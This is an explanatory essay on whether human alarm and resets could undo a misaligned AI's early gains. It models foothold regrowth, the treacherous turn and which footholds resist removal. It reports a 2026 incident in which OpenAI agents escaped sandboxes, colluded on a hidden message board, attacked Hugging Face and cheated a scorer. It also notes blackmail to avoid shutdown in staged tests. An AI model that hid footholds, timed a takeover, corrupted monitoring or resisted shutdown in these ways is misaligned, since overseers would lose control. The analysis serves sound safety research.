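# Human alarm and coordinated response as a check on AI takeover

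## What it would mean to undo an AI's early gains

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, come to hold decisive power over human society. Most accounts of it begin with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In some accounts the AI takes power in a single sudden move. In others it does so gradually, by obtaining a little computing power, a stolen password, some money or an extra running copy of itself, and using each of these to obtain more.

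A common reply to the second kind of account is that somebody would notice, engineers would shut down the servers, governments would step in, and the AI would end up back where it started. This is plausible, since people do respond to threats they can see. But whether their response would undo the AI's gains depends partly on how much the AI loses each time people act and how quickly it recovers. It may still come out ahead after losing nearly everything if it recovers before anyone acts again. Even small losses may prevent it from ever recovering if people keep inflicting them.

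### Footholds and momentum

A foothold is a resource or position that an AI holds without permission and can use to gain more. Momentum is the tendency of footholds to make further footholds easier to get, which economists would call increasing returns. Suppose an agent, an AI model that has tools and acts over many steps with little human direction, gets a working key to someone's cloud account. It can run more copies of itself there, and those copies can look for more keys.

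Experiments support parts of this picture. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI models could copy themselves in a chain across deliberately vulnerable test machines, with each copy attacking the next machine. Stopping such a chain requires disabling every copy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a very strong version of the momentum claim, that shutting down servers no longer works as a safeguard once an AI can replicate reliably.

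A copy of an AI adds nothing lasting if it runs out of paid computing time or an administrator deletes it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest look at how durable such footholds might be inside AI companies. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected that robustness to rise substantially within months. The companies could redact material or quietly withdraw, which limits how reassuring it is that METR found rogue deployments could not yet be made highly robust.

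An AI can gain a foothold without seizing computers. In one takeover scenario, a hidden group of AI agents inside an AI company tampers with the monitoring meant to catch it, then shapes the training of the company's next models so that they help hide the group. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to those models. The agents have little need to steal computing power, because the company supplies it.

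The counter-claim is that an AI's visible gains provoke a response that removes them. A warning shot is a visible event, short of catastrophe, that shows an AI acting dangerously and could prompt such a response. A reset is a response that cuts an AI's footholds back to an earlier, smaller level, and regrowth is their recovery afterwards.

Containment stops a threat from spreading or acting, without necessarily removing it. Eradication removes every remaining part of the threat, so that it cannot grow back when containment ends. An office that unplugs its network during a virus outbreak has contained the virus. If it reconnects the network while one laptop is still infected, it has only delayed the outbreak by some days. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that lifting containment of an AI before neutralizing the threat "resets the clock". He adds that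 a contained AI may leave dormant copies on consumer devices, to restart when restrictions ease. The only sure remedy he identifies is to keep some containment measures in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected networks and computers altogether. He doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and people could regain control only through enormous sacrifice, if at all. In these terms, the counter-claim is that people would act while the sacrifice was still bearable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control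 through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This matters for drastic responses, because a government that cut the power supply to stop an AI would remove some of the AI's footholds but would also lose the ability to run hospitals and water systems.

### What a response has to get right

Human alarm can undo an AI's early gains only if several conditions are met in the same episode. People must notice the gains, attribute them to an AI and judge them dangerous. Someone must have the authority and the means to act. The action must remove enough of the gains, and the AI must not recover faster than people can act again.

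*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and points out that the steps can overlap. An automatic limit on spending or network traffic can stop an agent before anyone understands what it was doing. The sequence is therefore less likely to fail than a list of steps suggests, at least for dangers that somebody anticipated when setting the limits.

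Critics most directly attack the assumption that people would notice an AI's takeover attempt. The strongest objection is that a sufficiently capable AI would not show itself until it could win, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A less obvious difficulty is identifying the intruder as an AI. An AI using a stolen key looks much like a criminal using one in the logs. A competent security team will cancel the key in either case, so a small reset does not require knowing who the intruder was. But a team that believes it has dealt with a petty thief will not look for copies of an AI on machines elsewhere, and it will probably not call the company that trained the model.

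How much alarm follows is harder to predict. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists demanding conditions. The event has to come early enough to matter, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result. A workable policy also has to be ready. Several plausible events fail to meet at least one of these conditions. A cyberattack on a power grid, for instance, might lead mainly to more spending on AI for cyber defense.

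That list requires more than a reset does. The essay counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against building superintelligence, whereas a company can cancel keys and wipe servers without any change in public mood. The stricter standard is still somewhat relevant to resets, because if development continues as before, the same company may soon train a more capable successor with the same fault.

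The people able to stop an AI are often not the people who know it needs stopping. The owner of a data center can switch it off but may not know that anything is wrong, while a government that does know may have no power over a data center abroad. Several groups, including RAND, have drafted response plans for loss of control. States usually apply pressure through sanctions, legal liability and even force, which work by changing an adversary's calculations or cutting off its supplies. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that these tools would lose effect on an AI that can replicate and secure its own computing power, and recommends preparing dedicated teams in advance.

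The response also has to act on the right target. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off one copy of a model does little if other copies are running, or if people and software have already acted on its output. Chin and colleagues list acting at the wrong time or in the wrong place among the ways control fails, even when whoever is acting has plenty of power.

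### A simple model of regrowth

The last link, the race between recovery and renewed action, lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose that a single number could stand for all of an AI's footholds, and that it doubles every *d* days. A response removes a fraction *r* and leaves 1 − *r*. To return to its old level the AI needs log2(1/(1 − *r*)) doublings, so recovery takes

*d* × log2(1/(1 − *r*)) days.

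The formula illustrates which quantities matter. Nobody has measured *d* for a real misaligned AI, and footholds do not add up to a single number in practice.

| Share of footholds removed | Recovery if footholds double every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 23 days | 100 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 47 days | 199 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 70 days | 299 days |

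An AI that loses 99% of everything it has gained recovers in about 20 days if it doubles every three days, and in about 199 days if it doubles every 30. Each further tenfold cut in what survives adds only another 3.3 doublings to the recovery time. The recovery time becomes infinite only with eradication, when the fraction removed, *r*, reaches 1.

People can of course act more than once. If they repeat the response every *t* days, the footholds multiply by 2^(*t*/*d*) between responses and then shrink to a fraction 1 − *r* of that. They keep from growing only if

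(1 − *r*) × 2^(*t*/*d*) < 1.

If each round removes 90% of an AI's gains (*r* = 0.9) and what remains doubles every seven days (*d* = 7), the interval between rounds, *t*, must be under about 23 days. A government that can organize a round every two weeks can therefore keep the gains from growing for as long as it continues, but if it needs two months to agree on each round, the AI will regain more than it lost.

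Delay before the first response does similar damage. If two weeks pass between the alarm and the first action, footholds that double every three days grow about 25-fold. Removing 99% of them then leaves about a quarter as many as there were when someone first raised the alarm. Footholds that double every 30 days grow by less than 40% in the same two weeks.

Steady doubling may itself be the wrong assumption. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, built a growth model for populations of misaligned agents that take over computers and start further agents on them. Part of the motivation was an incident of July 2026 in which agents at OpenAI pooled their discoveries on an unauthorized message board and attacked outside systems. In each round, agents succeed in adding to their number with probability *p*. Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and in the same round a fraction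 μ of the existing agents disappears, because a budget runs out or a defender finds them. If one round lasts τ, the population *N* changes according to

τ × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (κ*p* − μ).

When agents work separately, *p* does not depend on how many there are. The population then grows exponentially if *p* exceeds μ/κ, as in the simple doubling model, and declines exponentially if *p* is below μ/κ. When agents collaborate, *p* rises with *N*, which creates a critical population size. The population grows if it is above that size, even though no individual agent has become more capable, and shrinks if it is below, because losses exceed additions. Ecologists see the same pattern in animals that survive better in groups and call it the strong Allee effect.

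In one example, Crawley and Tanaka assume that 16 agents have a 10% chance of success per round, that the population needs a 20% chance to break even, and that each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by a little over 2%. The critical population size is then about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them die out and might well conclude that the model is safe.

This mostly supports the counter-claim, because a response need not remove every agent. If 10,000 such agents are running, a response that leaves 400 has in effect succeeded, because the remainder will dwindle without further action, while one that leaves 1,000 has only delayed their recovery. Vigilance afterwards also matters more than in the doubling model. If defenders raise the rate of loss by a quarter, the critical size given by the same formula rises from 463 to about 2,900, and removing 71%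 of the 10,000 would be enough.

Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy and do not claim to know whether present populations of agents are near any threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The model makes growth look easier than it would be because it leaves out the scarcity of computers to take over and the fact that a large population is probably easier to detect. It also leaves out what agents have learned, which makes growth after a setback look harder than it would be. If 400 of 10,000 agents survive and keep the notes of the whole group, they are in a better position than 400 agents starting from nothing.

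The doubling model has similar gaps, some of them large. Perhaps the worst is that it leaves out hidden footholds. If a tenth of the AI's footholds are hidden and responders remove 99% of the rest, they have removed only about 89% in total. The AI then needs 3.2 doublings to recover instead of 6.6, so the responders will believe they have twice as long as they do.

The doubling time, *d*, can also change. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI restarting after a failed attempt would have new and valuable knowledge from the failure. If that shortened the doubling time from seven days to five, 90% removals would have to come about every 16 days instead of every 23. Defenders learn too. They close the hole that let the AI in, and they usually respond faster the second time because they already know whom to call. Vigilance slows growth even when defenders have learned nothing new, because worried staff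 read the logs. If all this lengthened the doubling time to 14 days, a 90% removal every six weeks would be enough. But vigilance tends to fade, and an AI with dormant copies can wait until it does.

### Kinds of foothold

The value of *r* that people can achieve depends heavily on the type of foothold. An AI running only in data centers is technically fairly easy to shut down, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). For an AI that has spread widely across personal computers, the same paper leaves open whether a shutdown is feasible and suggests research into measures such as switching off parts of the electrical grid. Gruetzemacher names five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate at global scale: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. Cutting off any of them would contain an AI, but the disruption to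 everyone else would vary greatly. None of these measures would by itself erase a copy stored on a disk.

The table below sets out what removal would involve for eight types of foothold. The entries are judgments about typical cases.

| Foothold | What would remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in data centers | Operators shut down the servers and wipe their storage before restarting | Copies that had already moved elsewhere; backups; the flaw that let the AI in |
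| Copies elsewhere, such as on personal computers | Owners clean or replace every affected machine | Machines that nobody finds; dormant copies |
| Credentials (passwords, access keys) | Their issuers cancel and replace them | Accounts the AI opened while they worked; data it had already copied |
| Money | Banks and exchanges freeze the accounts; courts seize the funds | Funds beyond the reach of any cooperating institution; whatever the money has already bought |
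| Human helpers | Police arrest them, payment stops, or they learn whom they were working for | Convinced supporters; helpers who never find out |
| Knowledge of weaknesses | Engineers repair the weaknesses, which makes the knowledge useless | Weaknesses that only the AI knows about; systems whose owners are slow to repair them |
| Influence on successor models | Developers retrain from a version that predates the influence, using data and code they have checked | Traits that present tests do not detect |
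| Society's dependence on the AI | Organizations build substitutes and keep people trained to do the work | Dependence in every function that still lacks a substitute |

Removal gets slower toward the bottom of the table. An engineer can cancel a credential in minutes, but replacing a system that an economy relies on may take years. An AI can also use the gains it keeps to recover the ones it loses. If it loses every server and key but keeps one copy of itself and its knowledge of unrepaired weaknesses, it can obtain new keys and use them to get new servers. The number of copies deleted or accounts closed, which a company would most naturally announce, can therefore badly overstate how much of the AI's gains have been undone.

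An AI's influence on successor models can perpetuate itself, unlike a stock of stolen goods. In 2026, *Dynamical Models of AI Governability*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, modeled this influence as a contest between two pools of AI labor. Cooperative work tends to make the next generation of AI easier to oversee, and uncooperative work tends to make it harder. Each pool reproduces itself, some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and auditors find and fix part of the problem. Under the model's central assumptions, uncooperative behavior settles at about 25% of AI labor, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Detection and repair would have to be three to six times as effective as assumed to bring that share just under 10%.

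These outputs depend on uncertain inputs. In particular, the model treats all AI misbehavior as self-propagating, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today. The model's results about alarm are more useful. Observed misbehavior generally rises with actual misbehavior, so there is usually something to notice. But for every trajectory that turns out well, another looks almost the same from outside and turns out badly. There is also no single moment of handover, so someone who waits for an unmistakable event before ordering a reset may never see one.

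When people have come to depend on an AI, the difficulty lies more in their ability to respond than in the AI itself. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a loss of control that builds up over years as people rely on AI systems in critical sectors and lose their own skills, which can happen without any AI intending it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organization that keeps the legal authority to switch a system off, and physical access to the machines, but has no workable way to do without them. A hospital network that schedules its surgery and orders its medicines through an AI can turn it off in seconds, but would then have to cancel operations. People have to end this kind of dependence before the alarm sounds, because they cannot build and test a substitute, or retrain the staff who used to do the work, on the day of the shutdown.

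## Whether a misaligned AI would let its early gains be seen

People can undo an AI's gains only if somebody knows about them, so how well human alarm works as a check depends heavily on whether a capable AI would stay hidden until it could win.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this strategy the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While an AI is weak, it behaves well because people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. It keeps behaving well as it grows more capable, and acts on its own goals once it is too strong for anyone to stop. Until then it behaves just as a well-intentioned AI would, so years of good behavior are poor evidence that an AI is well-intentioned.

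The argument rests on a comparison. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, *q* its chance if it waits until it is stronger, and *s* the chance that it lasts until then without anyone discovering, retraining or replacing it. If it cares only about succeeding in the end, it should wait whenever

*s* × *q* > *p*.

If an AI has a 1% chance of taking over now, an 80% chance if it tries later, and a 50% chance of lasting until then, waiting gives it a 40% chance of success. Most replies to Bostrom dispute one of these quantities or doubt that an AI would estimate them well.

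Bostrom also imagined how the years before the turn might look from outside. Early AIs cause accidents, such as a driverless truck swerving into oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgment, developers build smarter ones, and the accidents become rarer. People in this story get many warnings and respond to them, but they conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true only until an AI is smart enough to hide its intentions.

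Yudkowsky and Soares make an extreme version of the argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that superintelligences "don't give warning shots", so any disaster that people survive and learn from almost has to come from a much weaker AI. They also doubt that there is a convenient stage at which an AI is frightening but still harmless, because they don't expect the damage an AI does to grow in proportion to its capability.

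Joe Carlsmith (2022) makes a more modest version of this argument in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. An AI that understands why money and computing power are useful probably also understands, or soon will, what happens if it gets caught taking them. The period in which AIs openly grab for power could therefore be very short, or never come, even if AI improves gradually. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, shows that AIs sometimes misbehave on a large scale where people can find out. It is weaker evidence about how long a period of open power-seeking would last, because those agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no evident plan to take power.

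### Why some AIs might act too soon

The treacherous turn requires an AI to judge correctly when it could win. An AI can excel at mathematics and still misjudge its chances against the rest of the world, especially since it cannot practice a takeover without risking discovery. If many AIs each estimate their own chances, the first to act will be one of the most overconfident.

Suppose an AI would actually need eight years of preparation, and each AI's estimate of that time has a random error with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate averages about 6.3 years among three AIs, 4.9 among ten, and 3 among a hundred. With a hundred AIs, the first attempt would typically come five years too early and would probably fail visibly.

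Variety among AIs has a similar effect even if every AI judges its chances correctly, because some may be impatient or inclined to take risks. If each AI independently has a 90% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them do is 35% for ten AIs and 4% for thirty. Carlsmith adds that misaligned AIs with different goals may have to contend with each other as well as with people, and one might gain by exposing another.

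Both calculations assume that the AIs err independently, which is doubtful. A handful of companies train the leading models, using similar methods and much the same data, and each model runs as thousands of copies. A hundred copies of one model will give closer to one independent estimate than a hundred. People also can't count on AIs to inform on each other. The OpenAI agents cooperated in July 2026 even though their developers had meant them to work separately.

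Rapid progress is a further problem for this reply. An AI built in two years that needs only one year to be ready would be ready before an AI built today that wrongly expects to need four. The essay *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that the old view that everything will seem fine until people have lost is less plausible than it used to be, because AI capabilities are uneven and takeoff may be slow or stall. Progress in 2026 has been fast, so that argument now depends mostly on the unevenness.

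Another reply concerns *s*, the AI's chance of lasting until it is stronger. Developers release new leading models every few months, and a model that expects to be replaced may prefer a poor chance now to none later. This is a valid reason to act early, but *s* must be very low for it to be sufficient. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success now and would have an 80% chance later, the AI should act now only if *s* is below 1.25%. The AI may also expect its successor to share its goals, in which case it loses little by being replaced. And an AI that gets some of what it wants by serving people has something to lose from a failed attempt.

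There is some experimental evidence that models will take risks to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found that models from several developers would blackmail a user in staged scenarios to prevent a shutdown. The victim of blackmail necessarily learns of it, so it is an odd choice for an AI that is scheming patiently. This fits the idea that a threatened AI may give itself away. However, Anthropic stresses that these were not real-world incidents, and models may behave differently in real situations. A threatened AI might also try something smaller, which would cause less alarm.

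These replies make it likely that people will see some misaligned AIs try and fail, if misalignment is common and progress is not too abrupt. They give much less reason to think that every dangerous AI will show itself. If the careful ones stay quiet, a careless one's early failure helps only if people then act against AIs that have done nothing visibly wrong.

### Whether alarm about one AI carries over to the next

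Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to blame the wrong thing. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would fix the problem. Bostrom describes the same wrong lesson, but here the companies also have a commercial interest in drawing it.

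A clumsy attempt may also look funny. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. People shared the transcripts as jokes, and Microsoft adjusted the product. The first AI to attempt something serious may well do it badly, because an AI that misjudges when to act also tends to misjudge how. Several attempts of growing severity would be harder to dismiss as jokes.

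Even people who take a failure seriously may fix only what they saw. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer that penalizes an AI for lying, which may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers have no comparable understanding of why a model misbehaved, and retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

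However, alarm about one threat can lead to action against another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some officials already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. Similarly, a minor disaster caused by a weak AI could lead to a ban on much stronger ones if enough people in government had prepared for it.

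Some measures work regardless of which AI caused the alarm. If a company replaces its access keys and limits what agents can spend, it hampers an AI that nobody suspects as much as the one that was caught, whereas retiring the model that was caught does nothing about the others. Tighter general security also lowers *s* for every hidden AI, which may push some to act before they are ready. That would expose more of them, but responders would have to handle several attempts at once.

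### Carlsmith's estimate of human correction

Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice an AI seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. He thinks correction could range from trivial to extremely disruptive. A laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. But if an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, eradicating it might require shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, and people might prefer to let it keep some of its power. He considers such a compromise possible but dire, since the AI would still have reasons to seek more power.

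Carlsmith expects warning shots, and thinks earlier ones are better because the AIs involved are easier to control and people have longer to learn from them. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and would presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same way. Carlsmith finds this too optimistic because recognizing a problem does not solve it, more capable AIs may produce fewer warnings whether or not they are safer, and some developers may press ahead anyway, which puts pressure on cautious ones to follow. He compares this to climate change, which governments had still not solved when he wrote, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

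On the other hand, he says, a serious incident can set off chain reactions such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to build less nuclear power, plausibly less than they should have. Fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. He can imagine a frightening enough failure leading to worldwide bans that would seem impossible in calmer times.

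The report ends with rough probabilities for catastrophe by 2070. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate, 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can build, at feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
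| Some AIs in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Two of these probabilities depend partly on how people respond. The fourth premise assumes in part that people will not have reacted well enough to earlier warnings, and the fifth that they will fail again after a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplied together, the two come to 26%, so Carlsmith thought that people would keep control about three times in four even if misaligned AI is hard to avoid and tempting to use. Some of that confidence comes from limits on the AIs themselves rather than from human alarm. Carlsmith was still fairly hopeful about correction, though he considers the overall risk disturbing.

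The estimates are uncertain, as he says himself. His low and high guesses for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, and a *Summary* of his later, shorter essay gives the same figure. The note announcing the change does not specify which premises he revised. Raising the probability of the first premise to 90% and the third to 60% would bring the total to almost 11% without changing the two that involve human response, so the revision does not necessarily mean that he became less confident in human correction.

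### Seeing the evidence and not acting

Another doubt is that people would see good evidence and do little. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, treated COVID-19 as a practice run. He had urged colleagues to use the pandemic to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. This should have been easier than restraining AI, because few scientists do such research, governments often pay for it, and no large industry depends on it. Yet after a pandemic that had killed millions, he saw almost no progress.

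His test case has changed a little since then. Yudkowsky and Soares noted in August 2025 that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for the research, though there was little or no global coordination. The Health Care Blog later reported new federal rules that restrict the research but mostly exempt computer-based work. This response came at least five years after the outbreak, and in only one country. A response that slow may be tolerable for laboratory safety, but it would be useless against footholds that double in weeks.

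COVID is also only one example, as Daniel Kokotajlo observed in a reply to Soares. Governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Kokotajlo put the chance of sensible action on AI at perhaps 10%. Other replies on the Effective Altruism Forum mentioned the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking and the American program to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Rob Bensinger answered that AI is harder than any of these, so a government would have to outperform every government in history. That is a fair point about building superintelligence safely, which was Soares's concern, but shutting down a data center or canceling stolen keys is much more ordinary work.

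How easily a dangerous technology can be banned seems to depend heavily on how much people want it. One participant recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons were not very useful in modern war, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. AI is close to the opposite case, because many people want it. Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample, since many states would have liked them, but two superpowers had the motive and leverage to hold the others back.

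The reply to Soares most relevant to resets is that he was looking at the wrong actors. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, hoped that warning shots would change what AI companies do, with or without new policy. A company can act within hours and already controls the machines. Two forecasters in the same discussion gave very different estimates. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but thought one would very probably redirect researchers toward safety. His figures imply at most a 5.6% chance that warning shots prevent disaster. Eli Lifland, who counted almost any event that frightens people about AI as a warning shot, put the chance of one at 75%, but expected so little benefit that his overall estimate was 0.66%.

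In a 2024 thought experiment, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, imagined a developer catching its best model trying to copy itself out of the data center. By then the model does most of the company's research, so giving it up would be enormously expensive. Colleagues who already worried about misaligned AI consider the matter settled. Others suggest that the model was confused or was imitating science fiction, and that some extra training will fix it. Shlegeris expected these skeptics to remain largely unconvinced, and he saw little chance of the company withdrawing the model without their support. His prediction concerns people under commercial pressure and doesn't rule out a smaller reset, since the company would presumably still stop that escape and tighten its security.

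The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on a similar decision. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find worrying but inconclusive signs that its most capable model, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is close behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on what to do. In one ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use after some quick fixes, and AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the committee restricts the model, investigators confirm the misalignment, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

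The vote is fictional and cannot establish how a real committee would choose, but it shows how a reset can depend on a few people's tolerance for uncertainty. Some readers object that a model as capable as Agent-4 would persuade the committee not to reset it, or would act before the decision took effect. The committee could deliberate without the model and cut it off before it learned the result, but that takes some discipline when the model does most of the company's work. Competition can make the choice harder. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has two strong rivals only one month behind, so it would lose its lead if it paused for even five weeks.

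A project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagree about AI risk, and it provides some evidence about what would change skeptics' minds. The skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The smaller increase may be reasonable, because people who expect such disasters to provoke a fierce reaction could think the remaining risk would be small.

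Alarm also depends on how much an event disrupts people's daily lives. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two kinds of cyberattack. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were technically advanced, and one of them cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but they left little impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline reached only the company's billing systems, but the company shut down the pipeline anyway, drivers lined up for gasoline, and the White House stepped in. An AI's early footholds, such as a stolen key, resemble the power grid attacks or something even less noticeable, because they disrupt hardly anyone's daily life.

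### The July 2026 incident as the last clear warning

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, called it a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last clear one. She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately, but the investigators found a large group that worked together for days on a plan to cheat, with some agents giving up their own tasks to help the rest. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, this felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

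In the takeover Cotra fears, a hidden group of agents corrupts an AI company's monitoring and then its next models, and eventually controls the company and the development of later AIs. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those AIs, and the group could seize power outright. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step, setting up a lasting hidden deployment, within about six months, or by around February 2027. This broadly matches METR's earlier expectation that rogue deployments would, within months, become much harder to remove.

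Some readers took her to mean that a takeover itself was six months away, so she added an explanation. Others asked how a group of agents inside a company could defeat an army. Her answer depends on militaries relying on AI, which governments could limit, and it is the least developed part of the sequence.

A more basic objection is that "rogue" may be the wrong word. The agents were pursuing a high score, and talking to each other or misleading the scorer helped them get one. Such an agent has no obvious reason to maintain a secret deployment after the test ends. But these agents had already worked on projects that outlasted any one of them, and a group pursuing good scores on every future test has a reason to persist. Cotra's forecast requires another jump in ambition as large as the last one, which she presents as plausible, but a single incident cannot establish the trend.

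Other readers blamed poor safeguards and thought OpenAI should have run the tests on machines with no connection to anything else. Isolating the tests would deal with attacks on outsiders but would do less about a threat inside the company, because agents that do the company's research need access to its code and computers.

She has two reasons to fear that the next warning will be less clear. The agents in July were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, but a later group might try to fool human investigators. Companies might also play down what they find. The reasons to expect early, careless attempts weaken the first worry, since some group of agents will probably be less careful. They don't weaken the second, because people outside a company learn of an incident there only if the company or an investigator makes it public.

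In Cotra's sequence, a reset becomes more disruptive at every step. At the beginning, the company could stop its agents and rebuild its internal systems from clean copies with some weeks' work. By the end, it would have to discard models that governments depend on.

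## OpenAI's agents in 2026: a clean-up that failed and a wider shutdown

OpenAI attempted two resets in July 2026. On July 5 and 6, its staff rebuilt a server that its agents had taken over, but the agents were back on the public internet within two days. Starting on July 19, OpenAI stopped the agents themselves, locked away the model responsible for most of the activity, and delayed other training. By late August, it had reported no return of the activity.

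OpenAI published a technical account of these events on August 26. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research. People noticed something on at least five occasions.

| What people noticed | What they did | What this removed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
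| Late May: agents leaving each other notes and using the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped it | Nothing | The agents' message board stayed in use |
| June 27: an alert about a scan of OpenAI's internal network | Investigated, but let the evaluation continue | Nothing | Agents controlled the server for eight more days |
| July 4–5: a server outage | Rebuilt the server by July 6 | The message board, unauthorized accounts, known weaknesses | Internet access returned after about 47 hours and a message board after about 63 |
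| About July 11: an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 | Access to Hugging Face | Agents continued inside OpenAI |
| July 19: an alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI shut down the evaluation, then the model | The running agents, their accounts, the server | No regrowth reported by August 26 |

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's actions can affect. It intended most agents to work alone and many to work without internet access. They could still install software through an internal service they all shared, called Artifactory.

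On May 8 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On May 12 another agent, missing a different file, left a deliberate note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared password for the service. By May 26 agents had also found a way through Artifactory to the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

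Around the same time, only about two weeks after the first note, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A shutdown then would have come before the agents controlled any server and before OpenAI finished training the model that later caused most of the trouble.

Agents had also left traces outside the company by then. On May 26 they used six Hugging Face account keys that someone had exposed online, and set up a relay on the site to reach other web pages. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) describes this as hijacking accounts and probing the site for vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack.

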